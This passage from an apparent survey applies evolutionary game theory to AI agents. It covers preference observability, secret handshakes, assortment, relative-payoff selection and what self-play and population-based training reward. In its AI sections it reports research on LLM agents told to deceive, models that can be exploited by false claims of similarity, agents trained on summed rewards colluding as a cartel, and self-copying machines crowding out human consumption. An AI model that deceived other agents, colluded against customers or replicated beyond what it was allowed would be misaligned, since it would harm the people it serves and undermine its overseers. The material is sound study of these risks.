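Any observability destabilizes hare hunting, but the worse technical standard remains stable against this handshake until observability, p, exceeds two thirds. The difference comes from the payoff to failed handshakes, which are far more common than successful ones when p is small. In the hunting game, a failed handshake gives an average payoff of 1, the same as residents get, so any success leaves the invaders better off. In the standards game, a failed handshake gives a payoff of 0, so successes must be common enough to make up for the failures.

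Tu and Juang studied the Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs and a separate population for each player. The handshake destabilizes defection at any positive p there too. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, so it cannot be stable when p is small. So at low observability, no outcome in which everyone takes one definite action is stable, and the theory doesn't predict what such a population would do.

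### Rare signals and unreliable signals

When p is low, agents seldom see each other's preferences, but what they see is assumed to be always correct. The working paper *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences* (Pardo, 2015) traced the surprisingly large effect of a small p to this assumption. The published version, *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017), proved that if the signal agents receive is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, no matter how often they receive the signal.

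Errors do a lot of harm because newcomers are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of a population of defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each always gets a signal about its partner that is right 90% of the time. A newcomer meets 99 residents for every other newcomer and mistakes about ten of those residents for newcomers, so it is usually wrong when it thinks it has met one. If it cooperates every time it thinks so, it earns 0.92 on average, while the residents earn 1.00.

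The newcomers in this example would spread only if they already made up more than about 6% of the population. So defection can resist a small invasion even when the signal is far better than Pardo's theorem requires.

### When each side has its own population

In the model of Dekel and colleagues, all agents come from one population. Tu and Juang modeled interactions with fixed roles, such as buyer and seller or parent and child. Each role has its own population, and agents compete only within it. When agents fully observe each other's preferences, stable outcomes in this model must be Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative makes one side better off without making another worse off.

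Visible preferences can produce a stable outcome where fixed strategies have none. Tu and Juang's example is Richard Dawkins's Battle of the Sexes, in which males are faithful or philandering and females are coy or fast. A faithful male and a fast female get 5 each, while a faithful male and a coy female get 2 each. A philanderer gets 15 with a fast female, who loses 5, and both get 0 if the female is coy. The game has no evolutionarily stable strategy. But if females are fast only when certain that a male is faithful, and males can see this, faithful males and fast females form a stable outcome. As with the wary cooperators, others gain nothing by trying to exploit these females.

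With separate populations, the efficiency result can fail as soon as observability is less than perfect. In another of Tu and Juang's games, two sides choose between two conventions. Under the first, both sides earn 5. Under the second, the first side still earns 5 and the second side earns 10. If their choices differ, both get nothing. With perfect observability (p = 1), newcomers on both sides can switch to the second convention whenever they meet, so the first convention is unstable. At p = 0.9, some of these attempts fail. When newcomers meet, those on the second side earn 8.15 on average, but those on the first side earn only 4.1, less than the residents' 5. The first side's newcomers die out, and the second side's newcomers then have nobody to switch with. The worse convention is stable at every p below 1, because newcomers on the first side earn less when a switch fails and no more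 than residents when it succeeds.

With three or more populations, newcomers can also work together in changing combinations, and their gains in some encounters can offset losses in others, so even a Pareto-efficient strict Nash equilibrium can be unstable. Tu and Juang prove stability under the stricter condition that any group of players deviating together lowers its total payoff.

### Preferences about whom one is dealing with

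In Dekel and colleagues' model, agents can have any preferences about what happens in the game, but they cannot care who their partner is. A resident that recognises a newcomer therefore has no reason to treat it differently from a resident that behaves the same way, and the handshake relies on this. *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) keeps the model almost unchanged but lets an agent's preferences depend on its partner's preferences. Residents can then punish newcomers simply for being newcomers.

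Consider a population in the Prisoner's Dilemma whose members cooperate with each other one time in five. A resident paired with another resident prefers to do the opposite of what its partner does, and is indifferent only when the partner cooperates with probability 1/5. With anyone else, it wants to minimize its partner's fitness, so it defects. The residents earn 1.56 on average, far below the 3 they would earn by always cooperating. A newcomer that uses the handshake to cooperate with its own kind can earn 3 when they meet, but they hardly ever do. It earns at most 1 against the residents, so it dies out and the inefficient population remains.

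Herold and Kuzmics proved that such preferences can support any symmetric outcome that gives each agent more than the minmax payoff, if p is close enough to 1. The minmax payoff is the most an agent can guarantee itself whatever its partner does, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Outcomes that give agents less than this cannot be stable, because a self-interested newcomer would always get at least the minmax payoff.

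The two theorems differ because they allow different preferences. If agents care only about what happens, full observability leads to efficiency. If they can also care about whom they are dealing with, observability makes almost any outcome possible, from near-universal defection to full cooperation. Herold and Kuzmics argue that allowing agents to care about whom they are dealing with is more realistic for people, citing an experiment by Charness and Levine in which workers responded differently to the same wage depending on whether it came from a low offer and good luck or a high offer and bad luck.

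They also argue that an efficient population whose members care only about what happens would not last once the wider set of preferences is available. Suppose such a population cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. New agents could appear who behave just like the existing members towards everyone present, but who would devote themselves to the welfare of a third type that doesn't exist yet. This devotion doesn't lower their payoffs while the third type is absent, so they might become common by chance. If the third type then arrived, they would cooperate with it while it defected, and it would earn close to 5 against their 3. Evolution need not follow this path, but nothing in the original population prevents it.

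Preferences of this kind can also make cooperation more robust. Suppose the residents cooperate with their own kind and with anyone they cannot see, but defect against strangers they recognise. A newcomer that always defects earns 1 when they recognise it, which happens with probability p, and 5 when they don't, an average of 5 − 4p. This is less than the residents' 3 whenever p exceeds one half, whereas the wary cooperators need p to be close to 1. The residents also don't need to know what a stranger wants, only that it isn't one of them. While they meet only each other, their behaviour doesn't reveal their hostility to outsiders.

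The result extends to agents that play many games, as long as they know which one they are playing. A population can then be stable even if its members earn less than the minmax payoff in some games, provided their average payoff over all the games is higher than the average they could guarantee themselves.

None of this helps an agent that cannot recognise others with the same preferences. Herold and Kuzmics confirm that, even with these wider preferences, stable outcomes must be Nash equilibria of the fitness game when preferences are hidden. As p rises from zero, the set of stable outcomes may grow gradually or jump at some level of p, depending on the game.

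## How visible are AI agents' preferences to one another?

Which preferences selection favours depends on whether agents can see each other's preferences, so applying the theory to AI requires knowing what one AI agent can learn about another. An AI agent can often learn something about another's identity, such as which company built it, and about its constraints, meaning actions it cannot or will not take. The theorems about visible preferences make the stronger assumption that agents know each other's motives, and AI agents rarely have direct evidence of those.

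### What agents can find out

An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can observe its behaviour, but this may not reveal its preferences. In an experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents running on large language models bid against each other for 10 rounds. They were instructed to signal cooperation by bidding low and to match a low bid. They lowered their bids together and settled on the outcome with the highest total payoff. Each agent could see that its partner was bidding low, but not why. These agents were following instructions, but a selfish agent would also bid low if this kept its partner's future bids low. The partner's behaviour might therefore change if the situation did.

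Two agents may also share the same weights (the network's parameters) because their users chose the same model. They are then likely to reason alike, but their users may have given them opposing goals. An agent with access to its partner's weights could run a copy of its partner, but it would learn only how the copy behaves in the situations it tests.

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. Ao and Wu (2026) note in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that OpenAI's Model Spec includes rules that users cannot override. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models likewise contains "hard constraints" alongside behaviour that users can adjust. These documents describe intended constraints, but they don't prove that training succeeded or show what a particular user has asked the agent to do.

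An agent must know which model it is facing to use that model's published specification. The Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between agents, requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" listing its provider, version and capabilities. Ao and Wu point out that the card doesn't certify how the agent will behave. An agent might also recognise a model by its style, since researchers have found persistent differences between models' outputs. Such guesses are sometimes wrong, which matters most when the agents trying to recognise each other are rare.

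Information of this kind supports cooperation only if an agent cannot behave differently while looking the same. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Suppose each player can replace its agent with one that the other player cannot tell apart from the original, but that takes any action its owner prefers. Then, if nobody randomizes, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

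An Agent Card is a weak signal of an agent's preferences, because the owner can change the agent's instructions without changing the card. Testing an agent in advance is also a weak signal, because the agent can behave well on the test inputs and differently on any input it can tell apart from them.

### Agents that read each other's programs

Source code can be harder to fake, because the code that a partner reads is also the code that runs. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they both cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1 instead of 3. This arrangement is fragile, though,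 because renaming a variable in one of the programs makes both defect.

A more flexible program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. "The two copies cooperate" is such a statement, because each copy would cooperate if it found a proof that the other will.

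Duclaux and colleagues put DupocBot in a population with seven other programs, including an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, and let programs with higher payoffs become more common. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5% did. They then gave the original eight programs only partial information about each other. More information increased both the level of cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the level selection produced, except in narrow ranges at low levels of information.

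Proofs are much harder to find for programs that nobody designed with proofs in mind. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs could read each other's source code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models may do better, because they can interpret code without proving anything about it.

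Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all 10 rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly for 88% of the programs after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and for 84% after they replaced every name in the code with a random string. The test is narrow because it involves only one very simple partner.

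They then had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of 10 stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new program of its own, which could read the opponent's current code while playing. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran the experiment 10 times.

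The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other, but mostly by adapting their own programs between stages rather than by writing programs that read code. From the second stage on, only about 10% of their strategies showed no link to the opponent's previous program. The agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

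Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which kind of agent would spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff maximizers took over from every starting mixture. So readable code did not ensure that cooperation won, and it revealed the agents' strategies but not the instructions behind them.

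Glass replaced programs with short documents in plain language. In each encounter, one player either shared a sum equally or kept it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' documents and decided what that player's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played against all nine, including itself, in both roles. The highest-scoring strategy, at 59.1, was to share with exactly those players who would share in return. Always sharing scored 48.1, and never sharing came last with 40.4.

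Two other models agreed with the first on 78 and 79 of the 81 decisions, so language models seem to interpret such documents consistently. But when two players each share only if the other would, their documents are consistent with both sharing or both keeping, and they cooperated because the model chose sharing. The documents were also binding because the model carried them out, whereas a real agent may not act as it describes itself.

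### Recognising a similar agent

Agents that don't know each other's preferences can also cooperate because they expect to reason alike. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma believes that, with probability s, its partner will make the same choice it does, and that its partner will otherwise defect. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's, it expects a payoff of 3s from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Even a selfish agent would cooperate whenever s is above one third. This reasoning is controversial because the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's.

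In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, then had them play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model made 10 decisions at each score. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with the switch complete somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

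The models' written reasoning usually appealed to their own payoffs and seldom to the total for both players, so their cooperation is poor evidence of altruism. They also probably can't judge similarity well. When they read another model's reasoning and rated the similarity themselves, they systematically rated it high. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to similarity scores that were random noise. A selfish agent might be able to exploit such models just by claiming to be like them.

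### When agents can fake their preferences

The models in the earlier sections fix how often agents see each other's preferences. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) lets selection act on the ability to deceive as well as on preferences. Each agent has a utility function and a level of sophistication, and higher levels carry a fitness penalty. When agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the other agent's preferences, hides its own, and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. The deceived agent then chooses the best action by its own preferences, given that false belief. If neither agent is deceived, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

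Suppose everyone has the lowest level of sophistication, cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earns 3. A deceiver can defect against a partner that still expects cooperation, which earns it 5, a gain of 2. If its sophistication costs 1.5 and the deception works half the time, it earns on average

3 + 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 = 2.5,

and it dies out. If the cost falls to 0.5, it earns 3.5 and spreads. Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of each level by its chance of deceiving the least sophisticated agents, and call the lowest such ratio the effective cost of deception. It is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Cooperation is stable only if this number is at least as large as the gain from defecting, which is 2 here.

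Lowering the cost of deception does not make defection stable, because the most sophisticated agents can still use the secret handshake to escape any inefficient outcome. When the effective cost is below 2, no population is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population then cycles endlessly between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperates and periods when agents with different levels of sophistication coexist and behave inefficiently.

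In training, the disadvantage of deceiving might be that it takes capacity away from other tasks, so the agent performs worse on them. This disadvantage might be very small for a language model that already predicts others well and writes persuasively. But even a large disadvantage might not protect cooperation among AI agents. Heller and Mohlin also consider agents that sometimes fail to see each other's preferences even when nobody deceives them. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, no population of such agents is stable, however large the disadvantage of deceiving.

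### Machines that build more machines

The people who buy and run AI systems may also struggle to see what those systems are doing. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines help produce more machines. Each machine turns electricity into output, and its software sets how many copies of itself the machine makes before it starts making goods for people. An efficient machine makes one copy, enough to replace itself, and devotes the rest of its output to goods. Occasionally an error creates a machine that makes slightly more copies.

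If buyers can read the machines' software perfectly, prices can keep faulty machines from spreading. Machines that make too many copies of themselves sell for nothing, so no firm profits by giving them enough electricity to multiply. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others, make more copies and spread.

In the intermediate case, a buyer sees a noisy count of how many copies a machine's parent made. Suppose the count is off by at most 0.1 in either direction, and the probability of an error falls steadily with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. A count above 1.1 then proves that the parent was faulty. Suppose buyers then scrap all its copies. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gets a count above 1.1 only 0.5% of the time, so on average 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005 of its copies survive, and the fault slowly spreads. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gets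 a count above 1.1 in 12.5% of cases, so on average 0.92 of its copies survive, and the fault dies out.

As a fault gets smaller, its chance of detection shrinks faster than its advantage. Ely and Szentes proved that a small enough fault can therefore always invade the efficient economy, however precise the count. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

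This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that machines copy their software exactly, that faults can be arbitrarily small, and that people can respond only through prices and the supply of electricity, not by repairing the software. It also depends on how measurement errors are distributed. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1.01 copies would be measured above 1.1 in 5% of cases. An average of only 0.96 copies would then survive, so buyers could stop it. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the probability of an error changes continuously, even at the edges of the range. Each price also depends on a single count. Buyers who could trace a machine's ancestry and average many counts would notice even a 1% excess.

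### An AI that cannot defect

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition favours AI systems without moral constraints. In Ao and Wu's model, people want an AI because it is constrained, but using it gradually destroys the demand for it. The AI's constraint is visible, while people's preferences are hidden and evolve.

Suppose people choose AI agents to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if their partner does. The payoffs are the same as before, except that a conditional cooperator values mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. She therefore does better by cooperating if her partner cooperates (6 versus 5) and by defecting if her partner defects (1 versus 0). Without AI, she cooperates only if she thinks her partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If 40% of people are conditional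 cooperators, that likelihood is at most 40%, so everyone defects.

Now people can choose between an unconstrained AI and a "moral" AI that cannot defect, and each person sees the other's choice before playing. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI can safely cooperate with anyone who uses the moral one. When two people with unconstrained AIs meet, both still defect.

A conditional cooperator who adopts the moral AI gains 5 whenever she meets another who hasn't, because mutual cooperation (6) replaces mutual defection (1). She loses 1 whenever she meets a selfish person, who defects against her. Adoption starts to benefit conditional cooperators once they make up more than one sixth of the population. As more of them adopt it, a new adopter can change the behaviour of fewer others, so adoption stops where gains and losses balance. Selfish people never adopt it, because they do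 better by defecting against its users.

Fitness leaves out the extra value that conditional cooperators place on mutual cooperation. The table shows what happens as their share falls.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average fitness | Fitness of selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
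| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first, both groups earn more than the payoff of 1 they would get if everyone defected. But selfish people gain more, so they become more common, and the moral AI becomes less useful to the remaining conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperators decline until they make up one sixth of the population, at which point nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects. Without the moral AI, everyone would have defected from the start, but both groups would have earned the same, so conditional cooperators would have remained 40% of the population.

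Ao and Wu then make the AI's constraint harder to see. If people see each other's choice of AI only half the time, the moral AI wins over fewer partners but exposes its user just as often. People therefore stop adopting it sooner, when conditional cooperators still make up one third of the population. With less visibility, the moral AI supports cooperation in fewer populations, but more conditional cooperators survive.

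The effect reverses if the moral AI leaves its user free to defect 10% of the time and partners cannot tell when. Conditional cooperators still trust the AI enough to cooperate with its users, who can sometimes take advantage of that trust or avoid being exploited themselves. This makes the moral AI more attractive, so people keep using it until conditional cooperators make up only 15.5% of the population.

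In the third variation, people see each other's choice of AI and can then refuse to play. If either refuses, both receive a fixed payoff between 0 and 3. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't. Everyone gets a payoff of 3, so selection no longer works against conditional cooperators. But other equilibria still favour selfish people. If the payoff from refusing is 0.5, some of these exist even when conditional cooperators make up only 8% to 17% of the population, a range in which nobody would use the moral AI if refusal were impossible. The model does not predict which equilibrium people would reach.

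## Which pressures do self-play and population-based training apply?

In most of the models so far, agents met at random in a large population, and selection compared types by their average payoffs. AI training often works differently. An agent in self-play meets only copies of itself, and a developer who ranks ten agents and copies the best one is selecting from a very small population. Changing whom an agent meets, or how its results are scored, can reverse which preferences selection favours.

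### Meeting one's own kind

Suppose that each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The number r measures assortment, the tendency of like to meet like. A few cooperators among defectors earn 3 when they meet each other and 0 otherwise, an average of 3r. The defectors earn 1, so the cooperators spread if r is above 1/3. A few defectors among cooperators earn

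r × 1 + (1 − r) × 5 = 5 − 4r,

while the cooperators earn 3, so the defectors die out if r is above 1/2. Between these values each type does better when it is rare, and the population ends up mixed. With r at 0.4, a third of the agents cooperate.

These cooperators cooperate with everyone and, unlike agents using the secret handshake, do not recognise their partners. They do well because they are paired with other cooperators more often than they would be by chance.

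Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, worked out which preferences assortment favours when all preferences are hidden. Write π(x, y) for the fitness of an agent that plays x against a partner that plays y. An agent they call homo moralis maximizes

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The first term is the agent's own payoff. The second, weighted by κ, is what the agent would earn if its partner acted as it does. κ is the agent's degree of morality: at 0 the agent is purely self-interested, and at 1 it follows a version of Kant's rule to act only as one could want everyone to act.

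Selection favours the weight that equals the assortment, κ = r. A rare newcomer that plays x among residents who play y meets another newcomer with probability r and a resident otherwise, so its average fitness is (1 − r) × π(x, y) + r × π(x, x). Residents with κ = r already maximize this expression. A newcomer that also plays y does equally well, but one that plays anything else does worse if y is the residents' only best response.

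In the models of Ok and Vega-Redondo and of Dekel and colleagues, selection favored self-interest when agents couldn't see each other's preferences, but those models assumed that agents met at random. If agents meet their own type more often than chance (r above zero), some newcomer can displace self-interested agents in any game where the partner's action affects an agent's payoff and the agent gets diminishing returns from its own action.

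If agents can randomize, the thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma change. Agents with the stable weight always defect if r is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if it is at least 2/3. In between, they cooperate with probability (4r − 1)/(1 + r), which is 43% when r is 0.4. Cooperation begins at a lower r because the first cooperator in a pair adds more to the joint payoff than the second. If one of two defectors switches, their joint payoff rises from 2 to 5, and if the other also switches, it rises only to 6. Newcomers that cooperate occasionally can therefore invade where full cooperators would fail.

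An agent that cooperates 43% of the time here strictly prefers randomizing to choosing either action outright. An expected-utility maximizer never does, because it values a gamble at the average value of its possible results, which cannot exceed the value of the best one. Alger and Weibull note that homo moralis therefore violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in general.

Morality in this sense also differs from altruism. Suppose everyone uses the worse of the two technical standards from the earlier example, which gives each agent a payoff of 1. An altruist uses it too, because switching alone would leave both agents with 0. An agent with κ above 1/2 switches anyway, since it values the better standard at 2κ and the worse one at 1. It does what would be best if everyone did it, even though this lowers its partner's payoff.

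In Alger and Weibull's examples, assortment (r) comes from inheritance and limited mixing. If someone inherits a rare trait from one parent, a full sibling also has it with probability 1/2, and a half-sibling with probability 1/4. If graduates learn their business values at school and partner with a schoolmate 30% of the time, r is 0.3. Each kind of interaction has its own r, so the same person may be quite moral within the family and quite selfish in a market.

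### Choosing partners

In *Partner Choice and Morality*, Wang and Wu (2023) let agents choose whom to play with, so that assortment results from the agents' preferences. Wang and Wu call a set of matches stable if every pair plays a Nash equilibrium given its own preferences and no two agents would both rather leave their partners for each other.

The most successful agents in this model value the pair's total fitness when their partner is of their own type, and value nothing otherwise. They always want to leave a partner of another type, so they end up paired with each other and choose the actions with the highest total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate for a total of 6. If defecting against a cooperator gave the defector 7 instead of 5, one agent in each pair would defect and the other would cooperate, because their total of 7 would exceed 6.

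These agents succeed even when types are hidden, because only agents that would gain from a proposal to switch partners accept it, and accepting therefore reveals something about what they want. A milder preference, which values total fitness with any partner and adds a bonus for a partner of the same type, does well when types are visible but fails in many games when they are hidden. An agent with this preference may stay in a bad match because it fears ending up with a partner who wants to lower total fitness.

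Self-interested preferences are rarely stable when agents choose their partners. When agents can't observe each other's types, even self-interested agents that value only matches with their own type are unstable unless every Nash equilibrium of the fitness game is efficient. They are therefore unstable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only equilibrium is inefficient.

The model assumes that agents can change partners without penalty and can see how others are playing. Agents can't choose their partners when developers assign their opponents. An online market where AI agents decide whom to deal with would fit these assumptions better.

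### Success relative to others

An agent can also get ahead by holding others back. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended evolutionary stability to small populations, where this matters most. With two agents, a strategy x* is stable if

π(x*, x) ≥ π(x, x*) for every other strategy x.

An agent that plays x* never gets a lower payoff than an opponent that plays a different strategy. Agents that try to maximize the difference between their own payoff and their opponent's would also choose x*.

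*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) describes a game in which this produces the worst possible outcome.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent gets a higher payoff from playing A than from playing B whatever its partner does, and both agents do best when both play A. If one switches to B, its payoff falls from 4 to 2, but its partner's falls from 4 to 1. The agent that switched is now ahead, so the selection process copies it. Once both play B, they each get 0. An agent that returned to A would get 1 but fall behind its partner, which would get 2.

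Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* applies the argument to firms. A firm with market power that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but it may lower its rivals' chances more. This can happen even if the rivals don't react, whereas the spiteful firm in the earlier market example gained because its rival cut output in response.

How much an agent gains from harming a rival depends on how many of its competitors it can reach. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, considers N agents divided into groups of n, with each group playing its own copy of the same game. A newcomer spreads if it earns more than the average of everyone else. The other players in its game make up (n − 1)/(N − 1) of everyone else, so the newcomer with the best chance maximizes

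own payoff − (n − 1)/(N − 1) × average payoff of the others in its game.

If all N agents play in one game (n = N), a rival's loss counts as much as the agent's own gain. If they play in pairs, a rival's loss counts 1/(N − 1) as much. The table applies this to the two-firm market, assuming that N firms compete in N/2 such markets.

| Firms in the population | Weight on the rival's profit | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
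|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | −1/3 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| 10 | −1/9 | 0.346 | 0.107 |
| 100 | −1/99 | 0.334 | 0.111 |

With two firms, competition drives the price down to cost. With four, the firms behave just like the spiteful firms that evolved when preferences were visible, even though preferences are hidden here. With a hundred, they are almost indistinguishable from self-interested firms.

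A large population gives this protection only if each agent affects few of the others. Suppose an agent in a population of ten can give up 1 point per game to make every other player in that game lose 2. If it plays each of the other nine separately, its average score falls by 1, while each rival loses 2 in only one of nine games, an average of 0.22, so the harmful agent falls behind. If all ten play in one game, every rival loses 2 and the harmful agent moves ahead.

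Population size also stops mattering if agents succeed by beating whomever they face. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) proposes a rule of this kind. In the standard replicator equation, types with above-average payoffs grow. Under the proposed rule, a type instead grows at a rate equal to the average margin by which it beats its opponents. In the game above, B beats A by 1 whenever they meet, so B takes over a population of any size.

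*How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes an intermediate form of their rule that subtracts only a fraction β of the opponent's payoff. In the same game, a population playing A can resist B when β is below 2/3, and a population playing B can resist A when β is above 1/2. When β is between 1/2 and 2/3, whichever strategy is already common stays common.

When teams compete, the same pressure can produce loyalty or spite. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, modelled two teams whose members each choose how much effort to contribute. A team's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and every member of the winning team receives a prize. With two members per team and a prize of 12, self-interested members contribute 1.5 each, while the evolutionarily stable contribution is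 2. A member might contribute 2 because it gives its teammate's payoff a weight of 1/3 (loyalty) or each opponent's payoff a weight of −1/6 (spite). They found that a range of combinations is stable even when preferences are hidden, with more loyalty making up for less spite, so the amount of effort doesn't reveal which motive produced it.

### What each training method rewards

Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure. Selection pressure determines which traits persist, so it requires something that can change. Two trading programs with fixed code may compete fiercely without changing. Training can also select strongly for particular traits in a team whose members never compete. To find a training method's selection pressure, we therefore have to ask which changes to an agent would raise its training score.

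Gradient self-play, the most common kind, adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. Suppose the network cooperates in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with probability x, and its copy with probability y. The network's expected payoff is

1 − x + 4y − xy.

At x = y = 0.5, the agent's expected payoff is 2.25. If only x rises to 0.6, the payoff falls to 2.10. If the copy changes too, so that y also rises to 0.6, the payoff rises to 2.44. The usual algorithm makes only the first comparison because it treats the copy as a fixed part of the environment, so it lowers x. The developer then updates the copy to match, and the process repeats until both defect.

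So self-play alone doesn't reward cooperation with copies. Although the two networks are always identical, the algorithm never tests a change in one together with the same change in the other, so the assortment that matters for selection is zero.

In another form of self-play, a developer makes many randomly altered versions of a network, lets each version play against itself, and keeps the one with the highest score. A version that cooperates more then has a partner that cooperates more, which corresponds to r = 1, and cooperation spreads. If each altered version plays against the unaltered original instead, r is 0 and defection spreads.

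Gradient self-play can preserve cooperation when the game is repeated, because a copy with a fixed policy can still respond to the network's earlier moves. If the copy already cooperates only with partners that cooperated in the previous round, the network does best by cooperating while many rounds remain. But if the copy always defects, the network gains nothing by starting to cooperate.

Training on summed rewards changes each agent's score to the total of both payoffs, a common choice for teams. At x = y = 0.5, a small increase in x lowers the agent's own payoff at a rate of 1.5 and raises its partner's at a rate of 3.5, so the total rises at a rate of 2. An agent's own payoff would rise at the same rate if its copy changed along with it, so in this case summed rewards push as hard towards cooperation as full assortment does.

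An agent trained on summed rewards is selected for the total, so it can look altruistic while caring only about its own reward. It may also cooperate with a stranger who defects, because the total is then 5, rather than the 2 they would get if both defected. Such cooperation can harm others. In the two-firm market, firms trained on summed rewards learn to act as a cartel, each producing only 0.25, so their customers pay higher prices.

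Opponent-shaping algorithms let an agent account for how its behaviour will affect what its opponent learns next. This restores the commitment effect even when agents can't see each other's preferences, because the opponent reacts by learning from the agent's behaviour. Suppose each firm expects its rival to respond as a self-interested firm would, by cutting output half a unit for every extra unit the firm produces. Each then produces 0.4 and earns 0.08, as if it gave its rival's profit a weight of −1/2. In the colleagues' project, the same foresight makes both work harder, and each earns 0.463 instead of 0.444. Whether opponent shaping is cooperative or aggressive therefore depends on how the other agent responds.

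The table compares these methods in the two games. The last two rows use Ireland's condition, in which an agent must beat the average of the others.

| How training credits success | One-round Prisoner's Dilemma | Output of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, with the copy held fixed | Defect | 0.333 |
| Own payoff, with the copy changing too | Cooperate | 0.250 |
| Sum of both payoffs | Cooperate | 0.250 |
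| Own payoff after the opponent's next update | Defect | 0.400 |
| Relative payoff, two agents | Defect | 0.500 |
| Relative payoff, ten agents in pairs | Defect | 0.346 |

Population-based training usually ranks agents rather than comparing them with an average, which can change the result. Ireland gives an example with four agents in two pairs. One agent's harmful strategy leaves it with −1 and its partner with −10, while the other two agents earn 2 each. The harmful agent beats the average of the others, which is −2, but ranks only third. If a developer replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best, the partner would be deleted and one of the agents that earned 2 would be copied, so the harmful agent would survive the round but would not be copied.

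Ireland also doubts that firms would imitate a strategy that bankrupts the firm using it, and considers a rule under which a new strategy spreads only if the firm using it at least breaks even. In the oligopoly model, this rule stops spite once profits reach zero. A developer could similarly refuse to copy any agent whose absolute score falls below a set minimum.

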